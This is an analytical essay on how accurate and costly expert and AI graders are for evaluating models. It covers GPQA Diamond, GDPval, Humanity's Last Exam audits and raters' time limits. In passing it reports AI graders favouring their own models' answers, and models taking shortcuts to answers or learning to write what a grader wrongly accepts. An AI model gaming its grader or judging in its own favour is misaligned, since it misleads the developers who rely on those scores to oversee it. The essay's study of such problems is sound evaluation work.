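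The grader agrees with the experts less often than they agree with one another. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the experts' kappa of 0.912 would mean that two experts disagree on about one decision in 23, and the grader's Macro-F1 of 78.7 would mean that it disagrees with the expert on about one in five. The chosen grader scored 89.5 in physics but 68.9 in chemistry, where no model scored above 70.2.

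Yet when Wang and colleagues used the grader to score whole models, its results differed from the experts' by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. Individual mistakes largely cancel when enough of them go in both directions. A ProfBench task has about 31 criteria. If the grader errs on 21 percent of them, equally often in each direction and independently, and all criteria count the same, the typical error in one answer's score is

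√(0.21/31) ≈ 0.08

or 8 points. Over 40 answers it shrinks to 1.3 points, about the size of the gaps they observed. The same grader can therefore be good enough to rank models and too noisy to decide which of two similar answers is better. Training has a further problem, because a model may learn to write the kind of answer that the grader wrongly accepts, and those mistakes don't cancel.

On some tasks, AI judgments seem about as good as those of a second human panel. Schmidt and colleagues had AI models compare search results and check each one against five criteria. The combined score correlated with people's average grades about as closely (0.79) as a second human panel's grades did (0.77). On another collection, which had about 287 text passages to judge per query, the method cost $3.72 per query. A graduate paid $35 an hour who spent two minutes on each passage would cost about $335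 per query. But deciding whether a passage is relevant to a search is easier than deciding whether a chemical argument is correct, so this result may not hold for the judgments that developers hire specialists to make.

### What experts notice that a rubric leaves out

An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain a false statement that the rubric's writer did not anticipate. ProfBench gives its grader only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the original question. This keeps each decision simple, but it doesn't ask the grader to flag other errors in the answer.

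The medical errors in Cecil and Freedman's study suggest that such surprises are common. The practitioners could assign a passage to more than one category. Of the passages in which they confirmed an error, 15 percent involved a number and 21 percent a citation, both of which a rubric can easily cover. Half involved other medical information, such as a wrong symptom. An expert writing criteria in advance can specify the correct dose but can't list every false remark a model might make about a disease.

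AI judgments can also shift with wording that an expert would ignore. On the original cases in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5 percent). The experimenters then changed the patient's gender or tone. In cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13 points, while the physicians' did not fall. These are older models, and they were recommending care instead of grading answers. Still, a developer who had checked GPT-4o only on the original cases would have concluded that it could substitute for a physician.

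Developers can limit these losses by having experts read a random sample of complete outputs, including those that the grader scored highly. An expert needs to read about 300 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1 percent of them. A general practitioner would charge about $6,500 to read that many at ten minutes each. The expert also has to recognize the fault, which may take much longer than ten minutes for the subtlest errors of a strong model.

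## Do paid experts working to a clock perform like benchmark validators?

The best figures on expert accuracy come from benchmarks, where specialists checked a limited set of questions, but most preference data comes from people working through a queue of tasks, often under a timer. If the timer makes experts much less accurate, the 77 percent label accuracy inferred from GPQA is too optimistic for a commercial project.

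A direct test would have the same experts judge items with known answers, with some items randomly assigned a vendor's time limit and the rest no limit. Neither OpenAI nor the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam report such a test of the experts they hired, so the comparison rests on different people judging different material. It suggests that working conditions matter more than job titles, since some benchmark validators had only a few minutes per question while some paid graders took almost two hours.

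### Time, pay and feedback

The tightest time limits on record are Google's. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reported that people rating answers from Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. In one task they received a user's question, the AI's answer, and a few AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned in its instructions that the answers might often misrepresent the evidence or add things that were not in it. Three minutes is enough to notice an unsupported sentence if the source is short, but hardly enough to look anything up.

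These limits applied to the contractors who refined Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They often had advanced degrees, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), but raters can make little use of their training without time to apply it. More than 200 of the contractors said they lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, which workers saw as an attempt to silence protests over pay and conditions.

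Vendors allow more time when the task is to write something. A first-hand account published in October 2025 in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes a timer that started when a worker opened a task. Workers initially had up to three hours for a multi-turn conversation, which included finding an image detailed enough to support two or three unrelated questions. Someone then reviewed and audited every task before the client received it.

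*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya, a former journalist who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took several hours. Managers never told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started and was cancelled a few days later. Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, arrived on a Sunday evening. She was asked to join a training call 45 minutes after signing the contract, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

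Other workers had similar nights. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge and New York Magazine, in which colleagues celebrate a 7 p.m. announcement of new work. One asks how long the tasks will last, another asks whether there will be time to sleep, and when nobody answers they exchange tips for staying awake. These accounts describe schedules and don't measure accuracy, but a project that releases work this way will collect some judgments from exhausted people, whatever the time limit on each task.

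The table sets these conditions beside those of two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI's GDPval.

| Role | Time per item | What the person works from | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, Humanity's Last Exam | 3–5 minutes | Question and its author's answer | One to three reviews per question |
| Grader, GDPval | 109 minutes on average | Request, source files and unlabeled pieces of work | Three graders per AI output |
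| Google rater, Bard | As little as 3 minutes | Question, AI answer, sometimes source sentences | Google pools many ratings |
| Writer, The Spinoff's account | Up to 3 hours | An image the writer has found | Review and audit before delivery |
| Writer, Katya's first project | Several hours | Nothing; the worker writes everything | Later review by other staff |

How raters are paid also affects their incentive to be careful. Vendors mostly pay for time, as GDPval did, so raters gain nothing from a correct label beyond keeping the job, and a strict timer prevents them from spending longer on hard items. Experimenters such as Wen and Palod added a bonus for each correct judgment, but a vendor can do this only on items whose answers it already knows.

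A reviewer who sees the author's reference answer only has to decide whether to believe it, which is faster than solving the problem but makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake. For that reason, some specialists in the 2026 physics audit had to outline their own approach before reading any solution. Preference work usually has no reference answer, so the rater must either work one out or judge by appearances.

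### Hired PhDs on GPQA Diamond

In 2024 OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with PhDs to answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 was the first model to beat them, with 77.3 percent. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists the experts' score as about 69 percent, and OpenAI later used 70 percent as its expert baseline.

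Comparing the new experts with the original validators on the same 198 questions is unfair to the new experts. A question entered the Diamond subset only if both validators had answered it correctly, so the validators score 100 percent on the subset, including on questions where they guessed. When the new experts guess, they can be wrong.

Suppose that half the questions in a large set are fairly easy for specialists, who get them right 90 percent of the time, and that they get the other half right 40 percent of the time. The average is 65 percent, as on the full GPQA set. Both validators are right on 81 percent of the easier questions and 16 percent of the harder ones, so the easier questions make up 84 percent of the selected subset. The validators' score on that subset is 100 percent by construction. Equally able newcomers would score

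0.835 × 0.9 + 0.165 × 0.4 ≈ 0.82

or 82 percent. If all the questions were equally hard, selection would not make the subset any easier, and the newcomers would score 65 percent.

The fairer comparison is with the validators' 65 percent on the full set, or 74 percent after correction. If each Diamond question had one answer from a hired expert, a score of 69 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, which covers both figures. The Diamond questions may also differ in difficulty from the full set, because the selection removed those that most non-experts could answer. The re-test therefore provides no evidence that hired PhDs do much worse than benchmark validators, but it could easily have missed a five-point difference. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the experts' time limit, pay or specialties, so we can't tell from it how any of these affected the score.

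The GPQA validators made many mistakes even though they had no vendor's deadline. In a passage that the blogger Belshaw quotes, the GPQA researchers attribute many of the experts' errors to the difficulty of the questions, not to disagreement about the right answer. Extra time helps with careless mistakes but helps less when someone doesn't know how to solve the problem.

### GDPval: experts with time to read

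*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing what paid experts do when the work resembles preference rating and they have enough time. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Each task consists of a request, often with source files, and finished work such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For the 220 tasks OpenAI released, professionals took an average of almost seven hours (404 minutes) to produce the work.

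Recruits needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants as task writers, and the average expert had 14 years of experience. Each task then received at least three human reviews, and five on average. The research team picked most reviewers from the best task writers and promoted the strongest reviewers to train others. The experts therefore got feedback on their work and had something to gain from doing it well.

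Other experts from the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, the source files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the rest by AI models. They ranked the pieces and gave detailed reasons. But style sometimes revealed which model had produced a piece. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

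Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, about a quarter of the time needed to do the task. OpenAI estimated the cost at $86 per comparison from the median wage in each occupation, which probably understates what such experienced people charge. Each model answered every task three times and three experts graded each answer, so a full evaluation of one model on the public tasks requires 1,980 comparisons. At 109 minutes each, that would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000 at median wages, though graders were presumably faster when they returned to a task.

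Despite all this care, two experts who graded the same output agreed only 70.8 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts with scores H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half an agreement.

This average probably overstates how often the experts agree on close contests. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5 percent of the time. Leaving ties aside, two people who picked GPT-4o at random one time in eight, without opening the files, would agree on 78 percent of comparisons (0.125² + 0.875²). For GPT-5, which won 39 percent of the time, the same method would give 52 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was indeed highest for the weaker models. This matters because preference data for a strong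 model consists mostly of close contests.

Experts who agree 71 percent of the time can each be right more often than that. Suppose one piece of work is better in each comparison, ties are rare and experts err independently. If each expert is right with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.708 gives a q of 0.82, and a majority of three such experts would be right 92 percent of the time. But the graders also considered structure, style and appearance, on which two good professionals can reasonably differ.

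OpenAI also trained an AI grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 65.7 percent of the time, only about five points less than they agreed with one another. Under the same assumptions, an AI grader with accuracy a agrees with an expert with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

which gives an accuracy of 74 percent for the AI grader against 82 percent for the expert. The difference in accuracy is larger than the difference in agreement because the experts' own errors also pull the AI grader's agreement down. The AI grader did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, in keeping with earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI released it as a cheaper option, not as a full substitute for experts.

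*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a newer check, leaves open whether AI graders have caught up. It used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with human work on the same public tasks, and the model's verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9 percent). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent. The study also counted a tie as a success for the AI, so its figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

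### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were nominally benchmark validators, but they worked almost as fast as Google's raters. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that question writers competed for prizes and that a question could go to review only if leading models failed it. Experts then reviewed each question up to three times, taking three to five minutes per review. They did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

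This procedure tends to collect wrong reference answers, even when the writers are honest and mostly competent. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong reference answer appears to have failed it, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 5 percent of submissions have wrong reference answers, all of which the models seem to fail, and that the models really fail 20 percent of the sound questions. The share of wrong answers among the questions that go forward is then

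0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. If expert reviewers catch a third of these, the finished benchmark still has about 15 percent. The inputs are invented, but they show that a filter of this kind needs unusually careful reviewers, because it passes them a much worse set of questions than the writers submitted.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, was the first to show how many faulty answers had got into Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company used human review and AI analysis to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research, and found about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

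The benchmark's organizers responded with their own review and estimated that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4 percent of questions overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent rises to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between the two audits therefore comes from how they counted objections.

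Neither way of counting gives the true error rate. Suppose three reviewers check every question, and each mistakenly objects to 5 percent of the sound questions and catches half of the wrong answers. Counting any objection catches 88 percent of the wrong answers but also flags 14 percent of the sound questions. Requiring two objections flags fewer than 1 percent of the sound questions but catches only half of the wrong answers. A developer can count single objections if a specialist will examine every flagged question, but if it simply deletes the flagged questions, it may lose many sound ones.

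If all of the disputed 15.4 percent of answers are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 85 percent. The problem is worst among the questions that strong models fail. Reviewers in the 2026 physics audit attributed 86 of 98 such failures to the benchmark.

### What a few more minutes are worth

The original reviewers had accepted every question that later experts disputed. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of hurried and more careful review, but the later experts were also different people, and they had reason to be suspicious because FutureHouse had already made the errors public. Some of the original reviewers might have missed the same mistakes even with an extra hour.

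The time-limited readers in Wen's experiment also misjudged many answers, but the experiment had no comparison group with more time. Measuring the effect of time on specialists would require an experiment that varies only the time limit.

A developer can still work out how much accuracy a slower judgment must add to be worth its price. If errors are independent, the number of labels needed for a given reliability is proportional to 4q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)², as in the earlier comparison of experts and non-experts. If an expert with 109 minutes is right 82 percent of the time, the figure implied by GDPval, and a hurried expert is right 65 percent of the time, one careful label is worth about seven hurried ones. Hurrying therefore saves money only if a hurried judgment takes less than about 15 minutes.

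| Accuracy when hurried | Hurried labels worth one careful label | Time at which hurrying breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 6 minutes |
| 65% | 7.2 | 15 minutes |
| 70% | 3.7 | 29 minutes |
| 75% | 2.1 | 51 minutes |

The break-even time rises quickly as hurried accuracy improves, so a developer could learn a lot from a small trial. The developer might ask 20 experts to judge a set of known pairs under limits of ten minutes and one hour, then compare the results before setting a limit for the whole project. The calculation also assumes that hurried experts make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they all judge by length and polish.

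A uniform time limit is also wasteful because some comparisons take two minutes, when one answer contains an obvious mistake, while others need a calculation or an hour of reading the literature. Raters who can carry over time saved on easy items, or ask for an extension, will spend it on the items that need it. A fixed cutoff most affects the hard items, which are the ones the developer hired specialists to judge.

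### Why some vendor datasets report kappas near 0.9

Expert agreement figures from different datasets measure different things, which is why they seem hard to reconcile. ProfBench's specialists had a kappa of 0.912 and the raters of HelpSteer3-Preference had kappas of about 0.9, while experts agree 71 percent of the time on GDPval and dispute a sixth of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

NVIDIA calculated the HelpSteer3 figures only after keeping the three closest ratings of each pair. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice. Keeping the three most similar votes therefore gives perfect agreement, even though nobody has read the answers. The effect was smaller in HelpSteer3 because raters used a finer scale and some pairs had only three ratings to begin with, but a kappa calculated this way is still mostly a result of the filtering.

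ProfBench's kappa owes more to the narrowness of the task. Two specialists can easily agree on whether a report gives the pH as 9.05, and less easily on which of two reports they would rather send to a client. Small disagreements also add up. If two specialists differ on one criterion in 23, as estimated earlier, the chance that they agree on all 31 criteria of a typical task is

(22/23)³¹ ≈ 0.25

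so they would mark at least one criterion differently in three answers out of four. GDPval's graders had no such list to work through. They had to notice the problems themselves, decide how serious each one was and combine everything into one ranking, and they could part ways at any of these steps.

A vendor that reports high agreement should say how many ratings it removed and what question the raters answered. The agreement between two randomly chosen raters before any filtering is closer to what a buyer needs, because it shows how much a typical label depends on who gave it.

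### What experts can judge when models score higher

Asking an expert to pick the answer to a closed question no longer adds much. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed three models at about 95 percent in September 2026. A model with that score misses about ten of the 198 questions, while an expert who scores 70 percent misses about 60. Vals AI has stopped running the test because it no longer separates new models.

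A model that scores higher on an exam does not always give the answers people prefer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, o1-preview scored 73.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4o scored 50.6 percent. Human trainers compared answers from the two models without knowing which model wrote each one. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks.

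Experts can also judge whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave 21 specialists with PhDs a total of 300 solutions by three leading models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The specialists marked 35.2 percent as shortcuts, in which a model guessed, searched through candidates or recalled a formula instead of deriving the result. The share was highest in mathematics (45.9 percent) and lowest in physics (26.5 percent). Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an AI model had already flagged, so these figures don't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary use.

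In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. Yet the answer is certainly right, since a number has only one prime factorization, and many mathematicians would have done the same with a computer. Whether the solution is invalid depends on the purpose of the question. By contrast, a chemist has found a real gap in the argument on seeing that a model recalled a compound and checked it against one measurement without ruling out the alternatives.

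A single specialist labeled each solution and then reviewed their own labels, so the study can't show how often two specialists would agree. It does show that AI models are not yet an adequate replacement for the specialists. The best detector that Ren and colleagues were willing to use, a panel in which no model judged its own work, agreed with the specialists on 75.4 percent of solutions. It found 61 percent of the shortcuts the specialists had marked overall, but only 44 percent in chemistry. These figures imply that about a third of the solutions it flagged were sound in the specialists' judgment.

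This kind of judgment matters for training because a reward based only on the final answer gives the same credit to a valid derivation and a lucky guess. Ren and colleagues told a model working on a set of hard math problems to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. Its score fell from 50.6 to 37.3 percent, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2 to 35.2 percent. Most of the lost points had therefore come from correct answers without a valid derivation.

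Experts can judge how serious a mistake is in professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues took cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a human's and asked other experts in the same occupation to rate it. About 3 percent of the ratings called the work catastrophic, meaning dangerous or harmful if anyone used it, and another 26 percent called it unfit for use. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23 percent of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A preference label records all of these cases as the same loss, although a wrong diagnosis matters far more to a hospital than a poorly laid out table.

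The graders' written reasons also helped OpenAI see what to fix, which it could not have learned from a bare choice between two files. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. OpenAI used these reasons to write a prompt that made the model check its files before submitting them. The prompt removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

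Experts are also useful when a request leaves things out, as real ones often do. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their tasks to 42 percent of the original length, omitting details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these versions because it had trouble inferring the missing context. A grader has to know how people in that occupation usually do the job to judge whether a model has filled such gaps sensibly.
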